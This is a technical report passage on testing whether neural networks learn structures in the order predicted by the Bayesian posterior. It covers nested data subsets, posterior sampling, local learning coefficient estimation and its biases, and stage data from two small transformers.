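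### Gradient dynamics

The order could also come from the way gradient descent moves through parameter space, with no role for the posterior. Consider a pattern that a network represents as the product of two weights, a and b. The product should reach a target s, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so two small weights grow slowly at first and then quickly. If both start at a small value ε, the product reaches half its target after a time of about

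(1/2s) log(s/ε²)

where time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For ε = 0.01, a pattern with s = 4 takes about 1.3 units of time and a pattern with s = 1 takes about 4.6. The loss curve has plateaus and sudden drops, and the stronger pattern comes first. But if the weights of the weaker pattern start at 0.6, it reaches half its target after about 0.3 units and comes first instead. The posterior has no starting point, so its order stays the same.

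The choice of optimizer can have the same effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) presents results for deep linear networks, in which the strength of each pattern is given by a singular value, s. Ordinary gradient descent from a small starting point learns the strongest patterns first. It has to escape a saddle point before learning each new pattern, which takes time proportional to 1/s. Spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of the optimizer Muon, avoids these saddles and finishes learning the weakest patterns first, in time proportional to √s. The data and the network are the same in both cases, so the posterior is too, and it can match at most one of the two orders.

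A third test is to change the order of the training examples, which the posterior does not depend on. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared ways of ordering training text for models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Ordering by verb variation raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average at the end of training, although the largest model did not benefit. Ordering by frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers (phrases such as "at least three") by about 14 points compared with a random order. The effects were confined to a few abilities, but the posterior for the full dataset cannot explain them. Comparisons partway through training are harder to interpret, because the examples seen so far also differ in content.

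Each of these experiments changes something the posterior does not depend on. If the training stages keep the same order across starting points, optimizers and data shuffles, gradient dynamics become a less likely explanation for that order. If the order changes, the same-order claim can hold only for particular training methods, and its defenders must name those methods in advance.

### Decisions to make before training

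The first step is to list the structures to track, each with a measurement that works on both checkpoints and samples from the posterior. In Filan's interview, Murfet explained that the overall loss is not enough because a large model learns many things at once, so steady progress on one hides a plateau in another. The list should include structures that may never appear, since leaving them out afterwards would hide failures of the strict shared-map claim.

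Some pairs of structures can appear in only one order. For example, an induction circuit cannot work before its first component exists. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* found that composite tasks mostly emerge after their component tasks, as any theory would predict. Researchers should mark such pairs in advance and leave them out of the score.

Researchers also have to decide when a structure counts as present. Elliott and colleagues assigned an agent to a phase when its policy's distance from that phase was at most 15% of the maximum possible. The choice of threshold can determine the order in which structures appear. If one ability improves evenly from step 1,000 to step 9,000 and another jumps from nothing to full strength at step 4,000, the gradual one comes first at a threshold of 30% and second at a threshold of 80%. The same threshold should apply to the posterior and to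 training, and the result should hold at several thresholds.

Kendall's tau is a suitable statistic for comparing orders. It is the number of pairs on which two orders agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten structures give 45 pairs. If the posterior and the ranking by loss agree on 40 of them, only the other five can favor one explanation over the other, so a study should report the score on those five separately. It must also repeat training with several random seeds to find out which pairs have a stable order.

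Each rival explanation needs its own written prediction for the same structures. These predictions are rankings by frequency, by loss saved and by description length, and the order in which a different architecture learned the structures. For gradient dynamics, the prediction is how a new starting point or optimizer should change the learning order.

The refuting outcomes also need precise criteria. The antecedent claim needs a minimum n for a valid crossing and a rule for whether a swap between two improbable phases counts. The same-order claim needs a limit on how many stable pairs may be reversed, and the two map claims need a margin of error in steps. Researchers should also list the technical failures that would make a result inconclusive, such as a stuck sampler, and the checks that would detect them.

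## Training on nested subsets of the data

The most direct way to observe how the posterior changes with sample size is to train networks on different amounts of data. Researchers can use nested subsets, which are training sets of growing size that each contain all the smaller ones. They can then check the solutions at each size for the same structures and compare the results with the stages of one long training run.

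### Building the subsets

The procedure has six steps:

1. Shuffle the full dataset once and record the random seed.
2. Take prefixes of doubling size: the first 128 examples, the first 256, and so on.
3. At each size, draw samples from the posterior or obtain the best available substitute.
4. Look for the same list of structures in every sample, with fixed thresholds.
5. Train one network on the full dataset, save checkpoints and apply the same measurements to them.
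6. Compare the sizes at which structures appear with the steps at which they appear.

In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026), Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues built their subsets this way from 131,072 sequences of news text. Nesting removes the noise that comes from drawing a new set at each size, so if a structure is absent at 1,024 examples and present at 2,048, the added 1,024 examples made the difference. The result still depends on the shuffle, because every larger subset includes the first 128 examples and anything unusual about them. Repeating the procedure with several shuffles gives a range for each critical sample size.

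Doubling the subset size at each step covers a wide range with few subsets, but at low resolution. Two structures with critical sizes of 1,100 and 1,900 would both first appear at 2,048, which leaves their order unknown. Adding prefixes between 1,024 and 2,048 would show which appears first.

Small subsets may also lack rare patterns. Wiegand and colleagues compared word frequencies in each subset with those in the full dataset and found almost no difference in subsets of 4,096 or more sequences, but that check mostly covers common words. A pattern that occurs in one in 10,000 sequences has an expected count of 0.4 in a subset of 4,096 and 13 in the full set. No learner can pick up a pattern that is missing from its data, so researchers should count the occurrences of each pattern in each prefix before attributing its late appearance to complexity.

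### Why a trained network is not a posterior sample

The easiest way to do the third step is to train a network on each subset until the loss stops falling. The resulting network can differ greatly from a draw from the posterior at that sample size, because the optimizer lowers the training loss without the posterior's penalty for complexity.

In the earlier invented example, phase B has a loss 0.01 lower than phase A's and an LLC 2 higher. At n = 1,000 the posterior puts about 45 times as much weight on A as on B. A network trained for long enough on the same 1,000 examples may well end in B, because B has the lower loss, and the experiment would then date B's arrival too early. It can also date a phase's arrival too late. In the toy model of superposition, training on 1,000 examples stopped at the 5⁺-gon, although most of the posterior was already at the 6-gon.

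In a few models, training ends at an exact sample from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) relies on one such result for noiseless linear regression with more parameters than examples. If the starting parameters are drawn from the prior, gradient descent run to convergence ends at a draw from the posterior. A modified training procedure gives the same result for infinitely wide networks. However, the internal features of these networks hardly change during training, so there is no succession of internal solutions to observe.

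### Substitutes for exact sampling

A long run of SGLD comes closest to the definition, because with very small steps and unlimited time the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Researchers who use SGLD to estimate an LLC usually add a term that pulls the chain back towards the checkpoint. Sampling the whole posterior requires removing this term.

Even then, the chain may never leave the phase it started in. If it must cross a ridge where the loss is 0.01 higher to reach another phase, the posterior density there is lower by a factor of exp(0.01n), or almost 500 million at n = 2,000. Sampling therefore gets harder as n grows, and the chain can get stuck at the sample sizes where the later transitions should occur.

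Another substitute is an ensemble of many networks trained on the same subset from different random seeds. This avoids the need for a sampling chain to cross a ridge in the loss. But the share of networks that end in a phase depends on how many starting points lead there, whereas the posterior depends on how many good parameters the phase contains. An ensemble is therefore poorly suited to estimating a critical sample size, though it works well for measuring how reliably training produces a structure.

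To check whether chains mix, meaning they move freely between phases, one group can start from a simple solution and another from a complex one, using an early and a late checkpoint from the long training run. If both groups settle into the same proportions across phases, the sampler is probably working. If each group stays where it began, the proportions reflect only the starting points, but the chains may still bracket the critical sample size. Chains that started in the complex phase leave it below some n, and chains that started in the simple phase leave it above some larger n. The critical sample size should lie between these two values.

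In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) used paired starts in a setting where they could also calculate the posterior. A teacher network with random weights labels the data, and a student network with the same architecture has to infer those weights. With little data, the posterior favors a solution in which no hidden unit of the student matches a unit of the teacher. With more data, it favors a "specialised" solution in which the units match. The change starts in the layers nearest the input and, within a layer, in the units with the largest output weights.

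*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler of the same family as NUTS, from random weights and from the teacher's weights. Beyond the transition, the posterior favored the specialised solution, but chains started from random weights could stay on a plateau at the old one. The optimizer Adam also tended toward this kind of inferior solution. The paper also measured how long both algorithms need to find the specialised solution as the input dimension d grows. The sampler had d² examples, more than the transition requires (0.02 to 0.30 times d², depending on the output weights). For two of the three kinds of output weights, the search time seemed to grow exponentially with d, and for the third the data were inconclusive.

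A chain with a random start can make a transition appear much too late. It can also produce false agreement with training, because the sampler and the optimizer may both be stuck at the same solution.

### Separating steps from sample size

Single-pass training uses fresh data at every step, so the number of examples seen grows with the number of steps. A structure that appears at step 5,000 may therefore have needed either 5,000 updates or the examples seen during them.

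In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained transformers in this way to predict the last token of four-token sequences from artificial grammars. In grammars with many rules per symbol, the networks first learned to use the neighboring token, after a number of steps proportional to the vocabulary size V, and then the whole context, after a number proportional to V³. In grammars with few rules per symbol, the networks learned everything at once, after about √V steps.

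The researchers' analysis of a simpler linear model suggests that these laws depend on the updates as well as the amount of data. In that model, the number of steps needed with Adam is proportional to 1/(η√B), where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves both the steps and the examples used, while making the batch four times larger halves the steps but doubles the examples. Switching to plain stochastic gradient descent changes the exponents, so that the linear model needs V steps instead of √V for sparse grammars, and V² instead of V for dense ones. The posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, batch size or optimizer, so these step counts cannot all be critical sample sizes.

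To separate the effects of dataset size and training steps, researchers train a network on every subset size, save checkpoints at the same step counts in every run, and look for each structure in every checkpoint.

| Result in the grid | What limits the structure |
|---|---|
| It appears at about the same step at every size | The number of updates |
| It is absent below some size, however long training lasts, and present above it | The amount of data |
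| It appears later in larger subsets | Both, because more data delays it |

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, ran such a grid with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained on 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces. The models produced good new images after about 100,000 steps, regardless of dataset size. They began to reproduce training photographs later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph in the dataset, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 2.5 million for 8,192. This delay was still proportional to dataset size when each update used the whole dataset, so it does not come from larger datasets repeating each photograph less often.

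If every model had trained for the same number of steps, this pattern would have looked like a fixed threshold in dataset size. At one million steps, models trained on fewer than about 3,300 photographs would have copied them and the others would not, so the transition would have appeared to be at n = 3,300. At two million steps, it would have appeared to be at about 6,700. This system does have a real data limit, a dataset size above which the network can't memorize the photographs however long it trains. But *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that in most practical cases memorization would take longer than any reasonable training run. An empty cell in the grid therefore shows only that the structure did not appear within the steps allowed.

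### Changing the temperature at a fixed sample size

A larger subset does two things to the posterior. It gives the loss more weight relative to volume, and it brings in new examples. Changing the temperature isolates the first effect. The tempered posterior is

p(w | Dₙ, β) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w)) φ(w)

where β, the inverse temperature, is 1 for the ordinary posterior. To leading order, the free energy of a phase becomes nβ Lₙ(w*) + λ log(nβ), so nβ plays the role that n had before. In the two-phase example, the swap at n = 1,460 should also occur with 5,840 examples at β = 1/4.

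If the mixture of phases depends only on nβ, the balance between loss and complexity explains the sequence. If the mixture differs between the two settings, the particular examples matter. Part of that difference will be noise in the measured loss. Suppose the loss difference between A and B has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples. Its average over 1,460 examples then has a standard error of 0.0026, which is enough to move the swap considerably from one shuffle to another. With 5,840 examples, the standard error is half as large.

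The opposite check is to raise β above 1 on a small subset. If a structure is absent at n = 512 and β = 1 but appears at β = 4, the 512 examples contained the pattern, but the posterior at β = 1 gave the loss too little weight for the better fit to offset the added complexity. If the structure does not appear at any β, the subset probably lacks the necessary examples, or the sampler has failed to find the solution.

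A series of temperatures also yields the free energy, through a standard identity:

Fₙ = ∫₀¹ E_β[n Lₙ(w)] dβ

Here E_β is the average over the tempered posterior. If the chains and the prior are confined to one phase, the integral gives that phase's free energy, up to a constant that depends on the phase's prior probability. The chains then don't need to cross between phases, though they still have to explore each phase fully at every temperature.

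### Free energy from next-example losses

Nested subsets can also grow by one example at a time. A Bayesian learner predicts each example from the ones before it, then updates its posterior. By the chain rule of probability, the losses on these predictions add up to the free energy of the whole dataset:

Fₙ = −log p(Dₙ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, Dᵢ₋₁)

For example, a learner who starts with a uniform prior over p, a coin's probability of heads, and sees heads, heads, tails gives these outcomes successive probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. Their product is 1/12, which equals the marginal likelihood, the integral of p²(1 − p) from 0 to 1.

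Lyle and colleagues describe the sum as the area under a Bayesian learner's learning curve. To test the correspondence, researchers would calculate the sum separately for a learner confined to phase A and one confined to phase B, then correct each sum for the prior probability of its phase. The posterior switches its preference from one phase to the other at the sample size where the two corrected sums cross.

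The critical sample size is much larger than the sample size at which B starts to predict better. The free energy formula implies that the expected loss on the next example is about L(w*) + λ/n. In the two-phase example, B therefore predicts the next example better than A from n = 200 onwards. But B has accumulated a higher total loss by then, and only makes up the difference at n = 1,460. The sample size at which two test-loss curves cross is therefore not a critical sample size, and in this example it is too small by a factor of about seven.

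The estimate is biased if each prediction uses a single posterior sample instead of averaging over the whole posterior. Lyle and colleagues prove that this overstates the free energy by an amount equal to the information that the examples provide about the parameters. This information is usually greater for complex phases, so the estimate tends to be biased against them. In the simple case of estimating the mean of a Gaussian, using a single sample doubles the λ/n term. Averaging the predictions of several samples reduces the bias.

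Widely spaced subset sizes also introduce error. If researchers update the posterior only when the dataset doubles, they apply a complexity penalty of λ/n to each of the next n examples, for a total of λ. Updating after every example would give a total of λ log 2, or about 0.69λ. Updating only at each doubling therefore inflates the penalty by about 44% and delays the estimated swap.

The identity does not hold for gradient training because the trained parameters are generally not samples from the posterior. In single-pass training, the loss on each new batch measures how well the network predicts unseen examples. The sum of these losses is a fair score for that learner, but it can be higher or lower than the Bayesian free energy. Once training returns to old examples, the losses no longer measure prediction of new data. Lyle and colleagues found that the sum of training losses still predicted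 the final test accuracy of ordinary networks, but they only conjecture that the sum is linked to the marginal likelihood in that case.

The number of steps to convergence cannot replace the sum either. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) relays an objection by Lotfi and colleagues that a model taking more steps to converge can have the higher marginal likelihood if it gave the first examples a high enough probability.

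### Results from growing datasets

No published experiment has combined all these steps in one network. Several have carried out parts of the design.

Wiegand and colleagues trained a small language model on eleven nested subsets, from 2⁷ to 2¹⁷ sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model had one attention layer and none of the usual feed-forward layers. Its word embeddings came from GPT-2, an older language model, and stayed fixed, so training changed only 2.36 million of its 79.6 million parameters. Each run made 150 passes over its subset in batches of 16. That is 1,200 steps for the smallest subset and about 1.2 million for the largest. (One passage in the paper has larger subsets receiving fewer steps, which contradicts its own formula.)

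| Share of full-data accuracy | Data needed | Share of full training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 7% |
| 90% | 29% | 26% |
| 95% | 56% | 49% |

A second experiment trained on every subset for the same number of steps. Accuracy again rose quickly and then levelled off, and the largest subsets did not consistently improve it. Much of the benefit of more data in the first experiment may therefore have come from the additional steps.

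The study measured only loss and accuracy on held-out text. It did not sample a posterior, estimate an LLC or look for internal structures, so it can't show whether the model passed through distinct solutions as n grew. The main results also come from a single random seed, and the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its held-out loss, a choice that has no counterpart in the posterior. The frozen embeddings carry information from GPT-2's much larger training set, so a model trained on a subset of 128 sequences draws on more data than those sequences.

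*Emulating Human Developmental Stages with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Binz and Endres, 2019) uses dataset size to represent a child's age. In one task, a cylinder moves behind a screen with a part cut out, and a Bayesian neural network predicts whether the cylinder will be visible. Infants understand this at about 2.5 months when the screen's whole middle section is missing, at 3 months when only the bottom is missing, and at 3.5 months when only the top is missing. The networks' error rate was below 10% on the first case with more than 512 examples, on the second with more than 4,096, and on the third with 8,192.

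The order matches, but the last two sizes are close together, and the paper lists no training sizes between 2,048 and 8,192. In a second task, judging whether a box on a platform is stable, the networks learned the two easier conditions first and then the two harder ones almost together. Binz and Endres approximated the posterior by variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to it. Their version treats all parameters as independent, so it can't represent a posterior divided between distant phases. They also compared the networks with children, whereas testing the correspondence requires a comparison with gradient training of the same network.

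Artificial grammars allow researchers to predict the data requirement of each stage in advance. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, generated sentences from a tree of hidden symbols, in which each symbol can expand in m ways and each level has v symbols. Two tokens are correlated if they share an ancestor, and the correlation is weaker if that ancestor is higher in the tree. A finite dataset contains random correlations as well, which hide the weak ones until the dataset is large enough. The size needed to use level ℓ of the tree is about

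P_ℓ ≈ v m^(2ℓ−1)

times a correction factor close to 1. With v = 32 and m = 8, the factor is 4/3, and the three levels need about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million sentences. The test losses of transformers trained on datasets of different sizes fell in steps that agreed qualitatively with these values.

Cagnetta and Wyart also measured how the internal representations of convolutional networks responded when they replaced one expansion of a hidden symbol with another, which changes the tokens but not the symbol. The representations stopped responding at about the predicted dataset sizes, which showed that the networks had come to represent the hidden symbol itself. This kind of measurement suits the fourth step of the procedure because it applies equally to posterior samples and checkpoints.

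The predicted sizes come from the noise in correlations and are not critical sample sizes of a posterior. Their derivation uses no prior, LLC or free energy, and the researchers had no proof that they govern gradient training. A Bayesian learner might need fewer sentences. The number needed also depends on the task. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) puts it at about m^L for classifying whole sentences from a tree with L levels, and deep networks match that figure. The grammars would suit a trial of the nested-subset design, because a posterior measured on them could be compared with both the correlation thresholds and the stages of training.

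In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) calculated the loss of each stage for grammars in which the shape of the tree varies, and confirmed by probing the network that each stage goes with the representation of a particular hidden variable. These results are also useful for such a test, but Parley trained on fresh data throughout, and how much data each stage requires remains open.

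*Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest theoretical match between a posterior and an algorithm related to gradient descent. The target is a sum of functions, each depending on one direction in the input space, and the strength of the k-th direction falls as k^(−γ). The best possible learner starts to detect the k-th direction when the number of examples n reaches the order of k^(2γ) d, where d is the input dimension. For γ = 1, the second direction needs about four times as many examples as the first, and the third about nine times as many. A spectral method that can be read as the small-learning-rate limit of gradient descent on a modified loss achieves the same optimal error rates.

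This result compares endpoints at different sample sizes, so it does not show the order in which a single run finds the directions. The strongest direction comes first, which a ranking by loss reduction alone would also predict.

### What the design costs

One pass over each of the eleven subsets, from 2⁷ to 2¹⁷ sequences, processes 2¹⁸ − 2⁷ = 262,016 sequences, almost exactly twice as many as the largest subset contains. The ratio is the same for any fixed number of passes. In the study by Wiegand and colleagues, training on the largest subset took about 124 hours on one graphics processor, and training on all eleven took about 249 hours in total.

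Training every subset for as many steps as the largest takes eleven times the compute of the largest run, or about 1,360 hours on the same hardware. Covering the whole grid of subset sizes and step counts takes no extra training, because checkpoints from each run supply the results for smaller step counts. The learning rate schedule must then not depend on the planned length of the run, because if the rate falls to zero at the end, an intermediate checkpoint differs from the endpoint of a shorter run. Using five shuffles of the data raises the total to 55 times the compute of the largest run, or about 280 days on one processor.

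Posterior sampling adds more computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo normally needs the gradient over the whole subset, so a move with 20 gradient evaluations takes as much computation as 20 passes over the subset, and a usable sample needs many moves from at least two starting points. SGLD avoids full gradients but needs small steps and long chains. It takes less computation to begin with every second subset size, find the intervals in which structures appear, and use the paired chains, temperatures and extra shuffles only for those intervals.

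## Comparing the order of learning with learning-coefficient rankings

Sampling the posterior at every subset size takes far more computation than one long training run. The free energy formula allows a test that takes less, because at leading order a solution's free energy at a given sample size depends only on its loss and LLC. Researchers can estimate both at checkpoints of a single run, calculate the order in which the posterior should concentrate on the solutions as the sample size grows, and compare it with the order in which the network learned them. The loss is easy to measure, so the test's reliability depends mainly on the accuracy of the LLC estimates.

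### How the estimator works

The definition of the LLC concerns the volume of low-loss parameters, which nobody can measure directly in millions of dimensions. The usual estimator measures how much the loss rises when the parameters fluctuate at random around a checkpoint w*. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, give the formula as

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

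where E is the average over a localized version of the tempered posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The inverse temperature β determines how rarely the samples have high loss, and the localization strength γ determines how close they stay to w*.

The formula follows from the free energy. With t = nβ, the excess loss near a minimum contributes about λ log t to the free energy. The derivative of this contribution with respect to t is the average excess loss, which is therefore λ/t, and multiplying it by t gives λ. For the loss w₁² + w₂², whose LLC is 1, each parameter has variance 1/(2t), so the average excess loss is 1/t and the estimate is 1.

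In practice, the estimation has five steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint and a fixed dataset, and measure the loss at the checkpoint.
2. Start several SGLD chains at w*.
3. At each step, calculate the gradient on a small batch and change the parameters by −(ε/2)(nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)) plus Gaussian noise of variance ε.
4. Discard the first part of each chain, if it has not yet settled, and average the loss over the rest.
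5. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

With n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, for instance, nβ is about 1,086. If the loss is 1.500 at the checkpoint and averages 1.520 along the chains, the estimated LLC is about 21.7.

### Temperature, localization and calibration

Watanabe's theory implies that the estimator is unbiased for large n if β is about 1/log n. For a million examples, nβ is then about 72,000. Such a large multiplier on the gradient requires very small steps, so the chains explore very slowly. Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size m and used nβ = m/log m, which is about 22 for the batches of 100 in their language model experiments. At this higher temperature the chains reach parameters with much higher loss, so the estimate describes a larger neighborhood of the checkpoint.

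Localization stops the chains from leaving for a better solution, but it also lowers the estimate. Take a single direction in which the loss rises as a·w². Its true contribution to the LLC is 1/2, whatever the value of a. With localization, its contribution to the estimate is

nβa / (2nβa + γ)

At nβ = 22 and γ = 100, a direction with a = 2.3 contributes about 1/4 to the LLC estimate, and one with a = 0.1 contributes about 0.02, so the estimate mostly reflects the steeper directions. Researchers can compare LLC estimates only if they used the same settings for all of them.

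As a rule of thumb, Hoogland and colleagues recommend the largest step size that keeps the chains stable, the smallest γ that keeps them near the checkpoint, and the largest β up to 1/log n. They plot the running estimate against the number of sampling steps to check whether it diverges, fails to settle, or drops because a chain has escaped. They also test the settings on earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier.

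Miki Aoyagi has derived the exact learning coefficients of deep linear networks, so estimates can be checked against them. Furman and Lau recovered these values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. In small nonlinear networks, their estimates almost exactly matched those from a slower sampler that uses the gradient over the whole dataset. Both tests placed w* at a known minimum, but a training checkpoint may not be at one.

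Lee and colleagues used deep linear networks to choose their sampler settings. They got better estimates with a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size for each parameter. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for local samplers, describes a similar variant called AdamSGLD.

Local sampling now works on much larger networks, but with strong localization. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied it to a model with 9 billion parameters, for a purpose other than LLC estimation, using nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000. With those settings, a direction would need *a* above 83 to contribute even 1/4 to an LLC estimate.

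### Errors at unfinished checkpoints

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but most checkpoints lie on a slope. A sampling chain that starts there can drift downhill, and if its average loss falls below the checkpoint's, the estimate is negative. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates this effect for a linear loss, which has no curvature. In this report's notation, the estimate for a linear loss with gradient g is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. At nβ = 22 and γ = 100, a gradient of length 1 gives an estimate of about −5.

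This error can produce the same pattern the theory predicts. As training settles and the gradient shrinks, the negative error shrinks too, so the estimated LLC rises even if the solution's complexity does not change. A rising curve is therefore better evidence if the gradient is small at the checkpoints, or if the rise persists with stronger localization.

Cai measured the problem in five small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. After the first pass over the data, the standard estimate averaged −3,161. Replacing the checkpoint's loss in the formula with the lowest loss along the chain changed the result to 235, and using the lowest loss found around the final checkpoint instead changed it to 4,323.

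An alternative formula by Toru Imai avoids this choice, because it uses the variance of the loss along the chain instead of its average:

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var[Lₙ(w)]

Adding a constant to the loss does not change the variance, so the formula needs no reference loss. It has a different weakness. Researchers usually measure the loss on small batches, and the random differences between batches add to the variance. Cai's correction evaluates each sampled parameter setting on several independent batches, uses the spread among them to estimate the batch noise, and subtracts it. In a test problem with λ = 1/2, the uncorrected formula gave 6.83 and the corrected one 0.58. (The sampler's finite step size accounts for most of the remaining difference.)

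Correcting for batch noise can reverse the apparent direction of change. Between the 40th and the 100th pass over the data, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Both changes occurred in all five networks. At the 40th pass, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value.

The corrected estimate still reflects more than complexity, because a slope in the loss also produces variance. The late rise disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss that varies linearly with the parameters. The size of the neighborhood also mattered. The early fall and late rise appeared together in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization strength, but the size of the rise varied widely.

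Batch noise affects the standard estimator less, because it largely averages out in a mean. Researchers who report a rise or fall in the LLC should still check that both estimators agree on its direction.

### From estimates to a predicted order

The test begins by dating each structure. A good method comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, who followed a language model's loss on individual tokens through training. They fitted each curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that connects two plateaus:

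ℓ(t) = ℓ_after + Δ / (1 + exp(k(t − τ)))

Here Δ is the total fall in loss, k its steepness, and τ the step at which half the fall has happened. Dating each structure by τ avoids choosing a threshold. The fit is unreliable for a structure that is still improving when training ends, because its final plateau is unknown.

Researchers then estimate the loss and LLC of the solutions between these changes, with the same sampler settings throughout. It is tempting to rank the solutions by LLC and see whether training visited them in that order. This is the wrong prediction, because the posterior weighs complexity against loss. Consider three invented phases:

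- A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5.
- B has a loss of 0.06 and an LLC of 9.
- C has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 9.5.

| Swap | Loss saved ΔL | Complexity added Δλ | Δλ/ΔL | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.04 | 4 | 100 | about 647 |
| A to C | 0.05 | 4.5 | 90 | about 572 |
| B to C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | about 282 |

A has the highest posterior probability up to about n = 572, and C has the highest from then on. B overtakes A only at n = 647, when C is already ahead, so B is never the most probable. Even at n = 572, where B comes closest, it is only about one-twelfth as probable as A or C.

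A training run that goes through A, B and C in that order would match the LLC ranking perfectly, but it would contradict the same-order claim, because the critical sample size is 647 for the first transition and 282 for the second. The antecedent claim would still hold if it allows swaps between improbable phases, because A is about 80,000 times as probable as either B or C when those two swap.

Ranking by LLC alone is also too easy a test, because any run whose estimated LLC keeps rising will pass it, even if the rise comes entirely from the shrinking gradient.

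The correct prediction can change with an error of 5 to 10% in one LLC estimate. If C's LLC were 10 instead of 9.5, all three swaps would coincide at n = 647. If it were 10.5, B would dominate between about 647 and 1,042, and the run through A, B and C would agree with the posterior. To allow for this, researchers can draw many sets of losses and LLCs from within their error ranges, calculate the predicted order for each set, and score only the pairs of transitions whose order rarely changes.

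Estimates from checkpoints also miss any phase that the run never visited. In the toy model of superposition, a ranking from training checkpoints would have left out the hexagon, the solution that the posterior preferred. To include such solutions, researchers must construct them or search for them in other ways, such as with different optimizers or starting points.

### How many structures a test needs

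The more structures there are, the less likely a random order is to agree closely with the predicted one. With ten structures, Kendall's tau for random orders has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a tau of 0.5 looks significant. But that only rules out learning in random order, which was already implausible. Ranking the structures by their frequency or by how much each reduces the loss might also give a tau of 0.5.

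The posterior's predicted order is best compared with a rival order on the pairs where the two differ. If there are five such pairs, a test at the 5% level requires the posterior's order to be correct on all five, which would happen by chance one time in 32. A posterior that predicts 80% of disputed pairs correctly will get all five right only about a third of the time, so the study would probably fail to detect a real advantage.

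With 16 disputed pairs, the test requires 12 correct predictions, and a theory that is right 80% of the time reaches 12 in about 80% of studies. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but they often are not, because one structure in an unexpected position can affect many pairs. A study would therefore do better with many separate groups of structures, or several tasks and architectures, than with a long list of related abilities.

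### Stages of two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues published the most detailed data of this kind, for the language model with about 3 million parameters and for a regression transformer with about 50,000. The regression transformer receives example input-output pairs from an unknown linear function and predicts the output for a new input. It first learned to predict zero, which is the best guess without using the examples (stage LR1 in the table below). It then learned to use the examples (LR2). In the next two stages, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones.

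Their table of stages contains the loss and LLC changes that the test needs. The last column here divides one by the other.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Δλ/ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1: bigrams | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | 11.3 |
| LM2: common longer sequences | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | 18.4 |
| LM3: first half of induction circuit | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | negative |
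| LM4: second half of induction circuit | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | 21.6 |
| LM5: no major change found | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | 5.2 |
| LR1: predicts zero | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 66.9 |
| LR2: uses the examples | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | 67.4 |
| LR3: specializes | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | negative |
| LR4: specializes further | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | negative |
| LR5: no major change found | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | 123 |

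If training followed the posterior sequence, the ratio would rise from each stage to the next. For the language model, it rises across LM1, LM2 and LM4, but LM3 breaks the pattern because the network had both a lower loss and a lower estimated LLC at step 8,500 than at step 6,500. By the leading-order formula, the solution at step 6,500 would therefore not dominate the posterior at any n. Counting the whole induction circuit as one stage does not restore the pattern, because its ratio would be 12.2, below the 18.4 of the stage before it. LM5 also breaks the pattern, but the LLC estimates are noisy that late in training.

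The regression transformer's first two ratios, 66.9 and 67.4, are nearly equal. The reported standard deviation between repeated estimates of its LLC is 4.2. Changing the LR1 increase by that amount moves its ratio to about 54 or 80, so we cannot tell from these data which transition has the smaller critical sample size.

The ratios are also far too small to be taken literally. A ratio of 11.3 puts the critical sample size for bigram statistics at about 42. Even if each sample is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, that is only about 43,000 tokens, while the model's vocabulary of 5,000 gives 25 million possible bigrams. The sampler settings are a likely reason for this. By the estimator's formula, an increase of 26.4 in the estimated learning coefficient at nβ = 22 means that the average excess loss along the chains grew by about 1.2, which is several times the fall in loss in any stage after the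 second. The estimates therefore describe a region much wider than the differences between the later solutions, and they miss its flatter directions because of localization.

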